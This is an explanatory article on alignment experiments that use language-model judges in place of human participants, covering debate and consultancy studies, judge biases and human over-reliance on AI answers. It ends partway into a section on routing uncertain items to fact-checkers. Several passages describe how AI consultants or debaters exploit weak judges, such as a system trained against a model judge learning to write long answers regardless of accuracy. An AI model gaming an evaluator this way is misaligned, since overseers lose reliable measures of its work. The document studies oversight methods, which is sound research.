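# When alignment experiments still need real human participants

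## What does a model judge replace in an alignment experiment?

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Much of it consists of experiments on supervision, in which an evaluator decides whether an AI system's output is right, or which of two outputs is better, and researchers measure how good those decisions are. Most such experiments today use a second language model as the evaluator in place of a person, because a model answers in minutes and costs little.

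A *model judge* is a language model that gives the verdict a human evaluator would otherwise give in an experiment. A *human participant* is a person whom researchers recruit to judge, rate or use AI outputs for a study. The findings are often meant to hold for people, who make different mistakes from models, so it matters exactly what the model replaces.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate helps a judge who cannot read the source text pick the right answer. It used both human and model judges, on a design that *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) had tried with human judges only. The source texts are science fiction short stories, most of them from the 1950s to the 1970s. Each comes with a reading-comprehension question and two candidate answers, the correct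 one and the wrong one that earlier readers had rated most tempting. Two copies of a strong language model are given the story, and each argues for one answer over three rounds, in at most 150 words per round. They support their arguments with quotations, which a simple program checks word for word against the story. The judge sees only the question, the two answers and the debate transcript, and then chooses an answer.

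In this procedure, called *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposing answers and a judge picks one. Researchers hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, so that an able opponent will expose a false case. They usually compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, right or wrong, and a judge, who can question it, decides whether to accept that answer. The consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Debate and consultancy are both *oversight protocols*, fixed procedures by which an evaluator reaches a verdict. The team can score them because it has the *ground truth*, a correct answer known independently of the judge. Here, the ground truth is the answer that every reader with unlimited time had picked.

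Hiding the story imitates, on a small scale, the position of someone who has to supervise an AI system that knows far more than they do. *Scalable oversight* means methods that let an evaluator supervise an AI system whose work they could not check unaided. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), gives the example of a model that writes code for judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run.

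### Four jobs that people do

In the example, the judge's accuracy is the result of the experiment. A model judge takes over the reading, the weighing and the verdict, while the stories and the correct answers stay the same. A team can check this substitution directly by scoring people and models against the same answers. Often, a model replaces only part of the human's work. In one of the human conditions that Khan and colleagues ran, GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and the human participant then read the finished exchange and decided. In their final human test, a model also chose each argument that people read from sixteen drafts, based on how persuasive it was.

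Annotators supply labels for others to use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to fine-tune language models, people score or rank outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their judgments, and the language model learns to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that much of the work on scalable oversight aims to produce training signals of this sort. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of that loop, in which annotators who cannot tell true from false reward answers for sounding true. A model used as an annotator replaces the human label itself, and its errors pass into any system trained on its labels. Annotators also produced the ground truth in the running example. If a model had done that job, the team would not know whether the answers it treated as correct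 were actually correct.

Some experiments study the person's own beliefs or behavior. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people what they believed about a scientific or technological claim before and after a debate or a consultancy, to measure how their beliefs changed. Other studies look for *over-reliance*, which means accepting wrong answers or advice from an AI system. UK AISI, in a list of problems that grew out of a 2019 paper by Irving and Askell, asks whether raters with an AI assistant ignore it or follow it slavishly. The model that replaces the person in such studies is a *simulated participant*, which is prompted or trained to answer as a particular kind of person would. This changes the experiment more than replacing a judge does, because the person's response is what the experiment is meant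 to measure. An experimenter who wants to know how often people accept bad advice would instead find out how often a model writes what a person accepting bad advice might write.

People are also the source of the values that a system should follow. Whether a reply was too blunt, or how much risk an assistant should let an adult take, has no answer key that exists apart from what people would endorse. UK AISI sets up its research problems on the assumption that an output has a quality somebody could in theory know, and that assumption is what makes scoring possible. Without it, a model can offer only a prediction of what people would say, and the way to check the prediction is to ask them. (Asking does not end the matter, since the same agenda counts moral blind spots among the sources of systematic human error.)

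### One round with a model, one with people

With a model judge, a script draws the questions (Khan and colleagues used 400 in their larger set). The debaters write their arguments, and each additional round typically takes 30 to 60 seconds to generate. The script gives the judge model the transcript twice, reversing the order of the answers the second time because models tend to favour an answer for its position. It then calculates accuracy by comparing the verdicts with the ground truth. If the result looks odd, someone reads a few transcripts, changes a line in a prompt and reruns the same questions, since the model retains nothing from the last run. Re-judging a whole tournament among 20 debaters with other judge models took the team from December 30, 2023 to January 2, 2024.

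To use human judges, the same team had to build a web platform and recruit 30 people through an annotation company. The judges trained for a week on 24 practice questions, seeing the correct answer after each, and for another week on 24 harder questions without seeing the answers. The team kept 21 of the judges and spent the next five weeks on smaller trials of prompts, debater models and word limits. In the final test, each judge had 47 questions over four weeks. After these eleven weeks, the team had 953 judgements that counted.

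Judging took up little of that time. The annotators spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 judgements, or roughly nine minutes each, and at that rate the final test took each judge about seven hours. The rest of the time went on recruiting and training people and waiting for batches to come back. Because people remember what they have read, the team could not reuse a story with judges who had already seen a question about it. That left 200 usable questions for all the human experiments, and every trial of a new prompt used some of them up. Michael and colleagues also limited each judge to one question per story, and their data collection lasted from February to August 2023.

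A team can run many more experiments with model judges than with human ones. Carro and colleagues ran 5 experiments with people and more than 40 with models, analysing 507 human decisions and over 75,000 model decisions.

### The case for fast iteration

Eleven weeks is very long by the field's working norms. *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (Perez, 2024) gives "getting ideas to work quickly" 70% of the weight in what Ethan Perez looks for in a strong collaborator. He advises trying an idea first in a chat window, with 10 to 100 messages, and leaving reinforcement learning until last. He also suggests cutting a test set to 1,000 examples or even 300. An experiment that is repeated often should take no more than about 16 hours, so that a researcher can read the result in the morning, decide what to run next, write the code, and start it before going home. On that schedule, eleven weeks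 would allow 77 overnight runs. *Tips and Code for Empirical Research Workflows* (Hughes and Perez, 2025) adds tools for working faster still. Hughes and Perez both worked on the debate study in the running example, so they knew first-hand what the human version of an experiment takes.

Perez argues that nobody can tell beforehand which of many reasonable ideas will work, and that the first to work may be the fifth or the twentieth on the list. A team that can test only one idea a quarter will probably never reach it. Early faults in an experiment also tend to be unrelated to the research question. Khan and colleagues found that debaters with the wrong answer kept conceding, which reveals the right answer to the judge and makes the protocol look better than it is. After they reworded a small part of the consultant's prompt, concessions affected a further 3% of the questions. Using human participants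 to find faults like these would waste their time and use up stories that they can read only once.

So there is a strong case for using model judges in the early and middle parts of a project, because they help a team learn faster. But learning faster doesn't establish that what the team has learned is true of people.

### The bridging premise

Any experiment that uses models as "stand-ins for human judges" (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024, *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*) needs a further assumption before its conclusions can apply to people. This assumption, the *bridging premise*, is that if protocol A beats protocol B with this model as judge, A also beats B with people as judges.

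The premise concerns the order of the two protocols and nothing else. It does not require people and the model to be equally accurate. Write M(A) and M(B) for the model's accuracy under the two protocols and H(A) and H(B) for people's. Then

H(A) − H(B) = [M(A) − M(B)] + [(H(A) − M(A)) − (H(B) − M(B))].

The first bracket is the advantage that the team measured with the model. The second is the change in the gap between people and the model from one protocol to the other. The conclusion carries over to people if they are better than the model by about the same amount under both protocols, however large that amount is. In the running example, model judges reached 76% with debate and 54% with consultancy, an advantage of 22 points for debate. Human judges reached 88% and 78%. People were thus 12 points better than the model under debate and 24 points better under consultancy, so the second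 bracket is −12 and debate's advantage among people is 10 points. Debate still did better with human judges, but its advantage was less than half as large. If the advantage measured with the model had been 8 points and the gaps had been the same, consultancy would have done better with human judges.

The problem for the comparison is therefore *differential error*, an error rate that differs between the conditions being compared. To keep it small, three things must hold at least roughly.

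A model judge must bring about the same knowledge to the question as the people it replaces. If it saw the story in training, it can't stand in for a judge who has no access to the story. Michael and colleagues thought GPT-4 had probably been trained on their public-domain stories. Khan and colleagues tested for this by having judges answer without the story or a debate. The model got 48% right, no better than guessing, and people got 60%, so the condition seems to have held well enough for these stories. It is harder to find questions about the real world that a model can't already answer. Carro and colleagues picked ten little-known developments in science and technology. Before any debate, Claude Sonnet 4 chose the correct statement 85% of the time, compared with 41% for the people who were about to read a debate. The raw gap overstates the difference in ordinary knowledge, because the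 team had balanced its human groups so that about half of each began with a false belief about the topic. Even so, a debate has little room to improve the accuracy of a judge that is already right 85% of the time.

A model judge and the people it replaces must also make similar errors. The model judges in the running example favoured longer arguments, were swayed by the order of the answers, overstated their confidence and sometimes believed quotations that the checking program had failed to verify. People, by contrast, were underconfident in debates. A preference for longer arguments does not distort a comparison if both sides write equally long ones. But when Khan and colleagues let debaters revise their drafts after criticism, the revised arguments won more often and were also much longer. The team could not tell whether the revisions or the extra length had persuaded the judge until it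 imposed strict word limits. Human limits can distort a comparison as well. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) raises the possibility that a debate grows too long for a person to follow, and a trial with a model that handles long transcripts easily would not reveal this problem.

The same arguments must also persuade both the model judge and people. Khan and colleagues rated their debaters on chess's Elo scale, according to how often each one persuaded model judges. Two of the weaker debaters were 139 points apart, yet people judging their debates were nearly as accurate with one as with the other. The better of those two was only 62 points below the strongest debater in the human tests, but people's results did differ between them. The team concluded that people and models "differ in what they are persuaded by". This evidence is only suggestive, because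 it comes from one batch of 519 judgements on different questions from the main test. Even so, this condition is probably the most worrying, because teams select or train debaters to win. Each round of selection against a model judge favours arguments that persuade that judge. If different arguments persuade people, the model's judgements will increasingly diverge from theirs as the debaters improve.

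In some projects, the model judge is not a substitute for a human. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tests whether a weak model judge gives better reward labels to a stronger model's answers when it also sees a critic's argument. That kind of training uses a model as the evaluator, so a human participant would be the stand-in. (People have filled that role in the study by Michael and colleagues, where the debaters, most of them from a university debate team, served as proxies for future AI systems.) The 2026 result still applies only to the particular judge model that the team tested. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo reached different accuracies on identical debates, so a team that moves its pipeline to a newer judge has to run the test again.

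## Do model judges and human participants reach the same conclusions?

### Three kinds of agreement

A model judge can agree with people in some respects but not others. *Item agreement* is how often they give the same verdict on the same question or output. *Level agreement* is how close their overall scores are, such as whether both reach about 80% accuracy with debate. *Ranking agreement* means that the methods being compared rank in the same order with either kind of judge. The bridging premise needs only ranking agreement.

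In this table of invented accuracies, the model judge is ten points below people on every method.

| Method | People | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 80% | 70% |
| Consultancy | 70% | 60% |
| No help | 60% | 50% |

A team choosing among these methods would pick debate whichever judge it used. But if the team had agreed to adopt debate only if it brought people to 75% accuracy, it would wrongly reject debate based on the model's figures. A constant error still does little damage, because a small sample of human verdicts is enough to measure it.

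A model judge can agree with people on most items and still lead to a different conclusion. Suppose people and a model judge each give verdicts on 100 debates and 100 consultancies (the results are again invented).

| Protocol | Both right | Only people right | Only model right | Both wrong | People's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 72 | 6 | 2 | 20 | 78% | 74% |
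| Consultancy | 72 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 74% | 78% |

The model judge and the human participants give the same verdict in 92 of 100 cases under each protocol. Yet people do four points better with debate than with consultancy, while the model does four points better with consultancy. This difference comes entirely from the eight cases under each protocol where they disagree. In those cases, people are usually right under debate and the model is usually right under consultancy.

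There is a simple limit to the damage. Let d(A) be the share of questions on which people and the model differ under protocol A, and d(B) the share under protocol B. The model's accuracy can be wrong by at most d(A) under the first protocol and d(B) under the second, so

| [M(A) − M(B)] − [H(A) − H(B)] | ≤ d(A) + d(B),

where M and H again stand for the model's accuracy and people's. With 8% disagreement under each protocol, the model's estimate of the advantage could be off by 16 points. That is more than the whole 10-point lead that debate had among people in the experiment with the science fiction stories. The worst case requires every disagreement to push the same way. Random slips would rarely do that, but a bias that one protocol triggers and the other doesn't could come close.

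### The same protocols with people and with models

Khan and colleagues found that debate beat consultancy with both kinds of judge, by 10 points with people and 22 with the model. When people could only read a finished transcript, a lead as large as debate's would have had about a one in a thousand chance of arising if the two protocols were equally good (p = 0.001). When they could also question the AI systems, the p-value was only just below the usual threshold of 0.05, at 0.048.

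Other runs also ranked debate above consultancy, so the ranking seems reliable for this task. Debate beat consultancy in every preliminary human trial that included both, even though the team kept changing the prompts, debaters and word limits. It also won with every judge model on the larger set of 400 questions.

The levels did not match, and this changes what a team would conclude about consultancy. Judging by the model, a single AI adviser who may be arguing for the wrong answer raises accuracy only from 48% to 54% and is hardly worth having. Among people, it raised accuracy from 60% to 78%. (The human figure for judging with no help comes from a separate batch of 24 questions, so the size of that gain is a rough estimate.)

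In a late 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who led the earlier study with human debaters, offered an explanation. He said the model judge was far too easy for a consultant to exploit and accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. The consultant argues for the right answer half the time, so a judge that always accepted its answer would score exactly 50%. A judge that accepts 90% of consultancies overall and scores 54% must be accepting about 94% of the correct ones and 86% of the wrong ones. It barely distinguishes between the two. Much of debate's 22-point lead with the model came from this weakness in the judge. Michael and his collaborators then trained a better-calibrated judge, whose stated confidence more closely matches how often it is right. Debate was still the only protocol in which judges became significantly more accurate as the debaters became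 stronger. The ranking therefore held with a better judge, which is stronger evidence for it than another run with the same flaw would have been.

Human and model judges gave different results on whether judges should be able to question the debaters. People were as accurate in interactive debates as in ones they could only read. This surprised the team, since asking questions lets a judge steer the debate towards whatever is still unclear. Every judge model did worse in interactive debates. The practical advice is to leave the questions out in both cases, but someone who tested only models would have concluded that interaction does harm, which the human results do not support. GPT-4-Turbo also asked the questions in all the model runs, so the other judge models were reading answers to questions they had not asked.

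The judges' confidence matters to anyone who wants to accept confident verdicts and review the rest. When the team discarded human verdicts on static debates with less than 75% confidence, 65% of the questions remained, and people were right on 94% of them. Keeping only the most confident verdicts did not produce high accuracy with model judges, because they were so overconfident, especially after consultancies. Debate still beat consultancy at every cut-off with both kinds of judge, so the ranking held here too.

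Model and human judges differed more sharply when the team pooled several verdicts on each question. Taking the majority of repeated verdicts from GPT-4-Turbo raised its accuracy by four points in debates and lowered it by up to half a point in consultancies. Pooling verdicts from different people raised accuracy under every protocol, and in debates it went from 88% to between 95% and 98%. This is probably because repeated runs of one model tend to make the same mistakes. If a model sides with most consultants, the majority of its runs will too. Different people make different mistakes, so a vote among them cancels some of the errors. A team that tested pooling only with a model would have concluded that it doesn't improve accuracy in consultancies.

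Across 20 debaters, the model judge's accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive. This is one of the study's more hopeful findings because it suggests that training AI systems to win debates might also make the outcomes more truthful. The evidence from human participants is much more limited. It covers only three debaters, and the two weaker ones argued about different questions from the strongest.

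### Nine tasks without human judges

The stories test only one kind of disadvantage, in which the judge lacks a text that the debaters have read. Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether debate also helps when the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less capable. They used nine tasks with 128 questions each, covering reading, mathematics, code, logic, science and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and the consultant. The judges were equally strong or weaker models, the smallest being Gemma 7B. The study took about five million model calls, a scale that would be impractical with human judges.

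Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. The team warned against reading too much into this, because a consultant who argues for the wrong answer half the time is easy to beat. Letting the judge answer alone is a harder baseline, and debate beat it on the reading tasks, where the judge could not see the article. On the other tasks, debate had a small advantage or none over this baseline when the judge was weaker than the debaters.

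The team also let an AI system choose which answer to defend, as a deployed assistant would. In consultancy, the judge was then equally convinced whether the system had picked the right or the wrong answer. In debate, the judge did slightly worse than in consultancy when the system chose correctly and much better when it chose wrongly. Training a system on these verdicts would therefore risk reinforcing its existing mistakes more under consultancy than under debate.

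Kenton and colleagues used no human judges, and that gap matters most for their disappointing result on debate. They suspected that their model judges did poorly with debates because language models see many direct questions in training but very few debates to adjudicate, so answering alone would suit them better. People have listened to others disagree since childhood, though rarely about subjects as technical as graduate-level physics. If the suspicion is right, model judges should be misleading when debate is compared with answering alone, because they would understate how much debate helps people. The team listed studies with human judges among the next steps.

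The accuracy levels in both studies are now mainly of historical interest. The judge models date from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy on a set of short stories is no guide to that of a current model. The pattern of results has more lasting value. Debate and consultancy ranked in the same order across judges and tasks, but the size of the difference between them, the value of interaction and the benefit of pooling depended on who or what was judging.

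### Debate studies in 2026

The May 2026 study *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* returned to tasks in which the judge can see everything. A stronger model writes a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle. In debate, a second copy of that model acts as a critic and says whether it agrees, and a weaker model then decides whether the solution is correct. In consultancy, there is no critic, and the consultant defends its own solution. This makes it a fairer comparison for debate than a version in which the consultant must defend wrong answers when assigned them.

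The study compared five pairs of models. In three, adding the critic cut the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, it made no measurable difference. The gains appeared when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. In the two pairs without gains, the judge checked the solution much less often with a critic present, and merely summarised the critic's objection. The study presents this pattern as a hypothesis, since five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

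All five judges in the comparison are language models, so the study doesn't test whether its results carry over to people. It does show that a human test would need to measure whether participants verify objections, because on its account debate helps judges who do and fails with those who take objections on trust. Model judges of similar design differed on this point, and people may differ too, depending on how tired they are or how hard the code is to run. The study also found that rebuttals added nothing for its judges beyond the critic's first statement. A team that dropped rebuttals from a protocol for people on that basis would be assuming that the same is true of people.

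Carro and colleagues (2026) used both kinds of judge and report that people correct their judgments through debate, while weaker AI models do not. The results therefore differ on whether debate works at all, which is more serious than a difference in scores. The cause is hard to identify because at least one of the models already knew most of the answers before any debate began, and the people did not.

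### Agreement on rating tasks

Outside debate, most evidence comes from tasks in which people and models rate a piece of text on a scale. Raw percentage agreement works badly for ratings. Two raters who give almost everything a 4 will agree most of the time even if neither is paying attention. Researchers therefore often use *weighted kappa*, which compares the disagreement they observe with the disagreement that chance would produce:

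κ = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than if each rater had kept the same mix of high and low ratings but assigned them at random. The quadratic version squares the difference between two ratings, so a three-point disagreement counts nine times as much as a one-point disagreement.

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth et al., 2025) used this measure on 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. Three communication experts, a group of online crowdworkers and three language models rated the conversations on 21 dimensions. Agreement between the experts and Gemini 2.5 Pro ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across the dimensions.

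| Dimension | Between pairs of experts | Between experts and model |
|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.62 to 0.73 | 0.86 |
| Practical advice | 0.69 to 0.81 | 0.74 |
| Demonstrating understanding | 0.37 to 0.47 | 0.59 |
| Empathy, as one overall question | 0.51 to 0.62 | 0.35 |
| Relevance | 0.44 to 0.58 | 0.23 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.35 to 0.51 | 0.17 |

Median agreement between the model and the experts across all 21 dimensions was 0.60, against 0.58 between one expert and another. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), a news release for the version in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reports that models judge empathy almost as well as experts. That is a fair summary of the median, with two reservations. The 0.60 compares the model with the middle rating of three experts, which is steadier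 than any one expert's rating, so the comparison with 0.58 favors the model. The experts also had little or no training in the rating schemes, and Kumar and colleagues regard the experts' agreement as a lower bound on what trained experts could reach.

The median also hides the dimensions on which a model would be a poor choice. Agreement was high when the text contained something plain to look for, such as a question or advice. It was lowest on whether the supporter dismissed the other person's feelings, which is probably what a team checking a companion chatbot for harm would most want to catch. Dismissals may have been rare, and kappa tends to be low when nearly every item gets the same rating. But the experts rated the same conversations and agreed with one another considerably better than the model agreed with them.

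The model generally did well where the experts agreed among themselves. Across the 21 dimensions, the kappas for agreement between experts and those for agreement between the model and the experts had a correlation of 0.67. This suggests that it makes sense to check whether people can agree on a question before testing whether a model can answer it. But the experts also agreed reasonably well about relevance and overall empathy, and the model's judgments there did not match theirs.

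Groups of human raters also differ from one another. The crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 dimensions. For nine dimensions, the researchers also had ratings from the people who had asked for support, and the crowdworkers came closer to these ratings than the experts did on six of the nine. Kumar and colleagues caution that the crowdworkers and the people who had asked for support may both simply have been generous. Even so, a model that matches the experts might be the wrong judge for a team that wants to know whether users feel understood. A claim that a model judge agrees with humans therefore needs to specify which group of people it was compared with.

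These figures all measure agreement on individual items. Kumar and colleagues did not set out to compare two ways of building a supportive chatbot, so a kappa of 0.60 does not show whether the model and the experts would prefer the same one.

### Steady judges and changing judges

A model judge that gives the same answer every time can still disagree with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. One gave identical scores every time for 97.3% of the answers and the other for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340, where 1 would be a perfect linear match, and their scores were too high by an average of 23 and 10 points. This is minor evidence, because the judges (LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B) were small and old by 2026, and the nine human raters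 had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another, which is very unusual for such a task. Whatever the numbers, repeating a measurement can reveal random error but not a bias that is the same on every run.

If the team then replaces its judge, the scores can change even if nothing else does. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) gave the same answers to eight judge models from two families and compared their verdicts with the labels in four datasets. On LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of answers designed to trick the judge, moving from the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to the 4-billion-parameter one raised accuracy from 46% to 62%. Of 18 tests comparing neighbouring versions, only this one and the same upgrade on another dataset remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. On a third dataset, the largest Qwen3 judge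 did no better than the smallest, and no judge was the best on all four datasets.

The more accurate judges were less biased, but they still showed some bias. MiniMax-M2.7, one of the stronger models in the study, changed 14.7% of its verdicts on LLMBar when Yang and colleagues swapped the order of the two answers. Running every comparison in both orders, as Khan and colleagues did, corrects for this. A change of judge halfway through a project is harder to correct for. If a team tests protocol A in March with one judge and protocol B in June with its successor, it can't tell whether a difference in results comes from the protocols or the judges unless it also reruns A with the new judge.

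Yang and colleagues found that using a panel of model judges adds little. When they took the majority of several verdicts from the smallest Qwen3 model on LLMBar, accuracy was 46.3% with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. The votes shared nearly all their errors, with correlations above 0.94 for the Qwen3 models. Mixing models from different families also helped less than it would have if their errors had been independent. This fits the earlier finding that pooling people's verdicts on consultancies helped, while pooling one model's did not. It also means that agreement among several model judges is weak evidence that people would agree with them.

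### Agreeing for different reasons

Even a model judge that matches people closely may be measuring something else. Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Neither Valid nor Reliable*, using measurement theory, the part of social science that studies whether a score captures what it is meant to capture. Of the seven kinds of validity they list, early studies of model judges relied mainly on *convergent validity*, which is correlation with an accepted measure. Model judges often do badly on another kind, *discriminant validity*, which is the degree to which a score is unaffected by things it should not measure. For example, a model told to rate how fluent a text is may let the text's relevance affect the rating.

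A model judge that agrees with people in testing may still be unreliable for overseeing training. Suppose a team tests its judge on a sample in which longer answers are usually more accurate. People check the facts and the model mostly rewards length, so the two agree on nearly every item. The team then trains a system to score well with the model judge, and the system learns to write long answers whether or not they are accurate. People and the judge no longer agree. The earlier measurement was correct, but the agreement depended on a link between length and accuracy that the training broke.

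Chehbouni and colleagues also question the human ratings that model judges are compared with. Researchers have often given human raters vague instructions, and when the human labels are uncertain, their correlation with a model's can come out too high. Their main example is SummEval, a collection of news summaries with human ratings that many researchers use to validate model judges. The original raters compared five summaries at a time and scored their fluency from 1 to 5. Of three later papers that tested models on the same collection, one wrote its own definition of fluency and used a scale from 1 to 3, one gave no definition, and one kept the original wording but added a confusing reference to "disfluency", a term for a speech problem. None showed the model five summaries at once, so any correlation they found was between people and models doing different tasks.

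This position paper argues from published examples, and its criticisms do not apply equally to every experiment. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. scored their judges against correct answers, so vague human ratings could not inflate the results. But judges in both experiments could still use shortcuts. A judge can pick the right answer because its defender quoted more of the story. People and models may both do this until someone trains a debater to quote heavily in defence of the wrong answer. To find out whether their verdicts would still match, a team has to deliberately break the link between quoting more and being right, for example by giving both kinds of judge debates in which the wrong side has the longer quotations.

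## What mistakes do people make when they oversee AI systems?

To tell whether a model judge makes the same mistakes as people, we need to know what mistakes people make. The debate studies show only some of them, because the consultants in those studies are right only half the time. An AI system in ordinary use is right far more often, so people come to expect it to be right, and that expectation can mislead them when they check its work.

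### Checking a system that is usually right

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) recreated this situation with people who knew little about the subject. In their first study, 192 paid participants recruited through the website Prolific each answered four two-choice questions with the help of a GPT-3.5 chatbot. There was one question each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language that hardly anyone speaks. The team had tested the model on every question beforehand and arranged the sets so that it was right on exactly three of each participant's four questions. Participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

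Participants gave a probability for each answer before and after the conversation. They could ask the chatbot anything and restart the conversation to cross-examine it, but could not look anything up. Half first read two arguments that the model had written, one for each answer, which is close to a single round of debate.

People answered 55% of the questions correctly before the conversation, only slightly better than guessing, and 71% afterwards. The model alone scored 75%, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.007). On average, participants would have done better by copying the model's answers than they did by questioning it.

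Participants sometimes trusted the model too much and sometimes too little. The model gave each of the 192 participants one wrong answer, and only 72 of them reached the right answer on that question. Their overall accuracy of 71% means that they also got about 100 of the 576 questions wrong where the model was right, so doubting the model caused more errors than it corrected.

Participants did move less towards the model's answer when it was wrong, though. Someone who began with 50% confidence in that answer would, after the average shift, have ended at about 69% if it was wrong and 82% if it was right. In 40 of the 72 successes, participants caught the model contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several replies, or both. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had chosen the wrong one beforehand. Recchia and colleagues point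 out that looking for contradictions would fail against a model that was wrong but consistent.

People who read arguments for both answers reached a final accuracy of 73%, against 69% for those who did not, but the difference in how much the two groups improved was not significant (p = 0.43). When the model was wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate (p < 0.001). The team had not planned that comparison in advance, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

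Testing model judges instead of people might have led to a similar conclusion. An opposing argument also helped Kenton and colleagues' model judges most when the AI system had chosen the wrong side. The judges did slightly worse with an opposing argument when the system had chosen correctly, but Recchia and colleagues did not find this decline in people. The two experiments used different questions, so the comparison is only rough.

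### More time and a search engine

Participants in the first study had spent about seven minutes on each question and had no outside sources, so they might have caught more errors under better conditions. For a second study, the team hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, gave each of them 48 questions over several weeks, asked for about 20 minutes of online research per question, and paid $17.50 a question. Everyone saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and its reasoning. Half of the participants also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

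The list did not help. People who had it answered 73% of the questions correctly, compared with 74% for people without it (p = 0.19). In both groups, people became more confident in GPT-4's answer after doing their research, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened among the 39 people in the second wave of the study, who earned an extra $15 for every question they got right.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. GPT-4's reasoning typically made several claims. Someone who found a web page confirming one of them may have counted it in favour of the conclusion, even though the mistake was in another step. Over many questions, a person who weighed the evidence evenly should, on average, become less sure of wrong answers while searching, unless the web tends to mislead on those questions.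 The study can't fully rule out the possibility that the web was misleading, because it did not randomly assign anyone to do the same research without seeing GPT-4's answer.

The study did include ten people who worked without any AI help, though the team recruited them separately. Their average was also 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and two of them outscored all 106 main participants. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer does harm. But scores varied less among those who saw GPT-4's answers, with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 points, compared with 12 points in the unaided group. Most people who saw the answers scored close to GPT-4's 75%, as they would have if they had mostly deferred to it.

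These null results apply to two simple aids, tested on two-choice questions in four specialist subjects, where unaided guesses were little better than chance and the model was right three times in four. The second study had a 90% chance of detecting an improvement of about eight points, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. In the first study, the team chose the number of participants for comparing people with the model, but comparing two groups of people requires more. The lists were also not very good, as experts thought only about 40% of the items would steer a non-expert in a useful direction. In the first wave of the second study, people with the list did slightly worse than people without it (72% against 74%, p = 0.027), and in the second wave there was no difference.

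These findings provide a harder baseline, which is a person who has already seen the system's own answer. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight protocol had beaten that baseline with human judges and a modern frontier model. The findings don't show that debate between trained debaters fails to help people.

### An earlier success, reconsidered

These results were disappointing because an earlier experiment had suggested that people could get good answers out of a model they could not fully trust. Bowman and colleagues (2022) found that people talking to an unreliable model did better than either the people or the model alone, both on a set of reading-comprehension questions and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects.

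Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they got a wrong one (p = 0.013). In a replication by the original team, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If careful questioning had made people accurate, we would expect longer conversations to have led to right answers more often. The reanalysis suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

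Some invented figures show how a person and a model together could score higher than either would alone. Suppose the person knows the answers to 30% of the questions and guesses the rest from four options, for a score of 47.5%. The model is right on 60%, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers what they know and copies the model otherwise, the pair scores 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.60 = 72%. The person has not caught any errors by examining the model's reasoning. The whole gain over the model comes from questions that the person knew and the model didn't, so it disappears once the model knows those answers too.

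This reading is plausible but not proven. Hard questions probably lead to longer conversations whatever strategy people use, and that alone could produce the pattern. In the reading-comprehension data, conversation length was not linked to accuracy, so the explanation does not account for the gain there. If it is right about MMLU, a model judge could easily have given a different result. A weaker model from the same family as the system it judges probably contains little knowledge that the stronger one lacks, so the pair would have had little to combine.

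### Sending the uncertain items to people

If people contribute most where they can do something the system can't, a team could ask them about those cases and leave the rest to the model. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025). The task was to decide whether a single sentence was factually accurate. The 1,918 sentences came from replies that Google's chatbot gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence, and their majority verdict served as ground truth.

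The team trained a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro to do the same job. It splits the sentence into separate claims, searches the web, selects quotations, explains what they imply for each claim and gives a verdict. The team ran it 50 times on every sentence and threw out badly formatted results. The most common verdict became the AI's rating, and the share of the remaining runs that gave that verdict became the AI's confidence in that rating.

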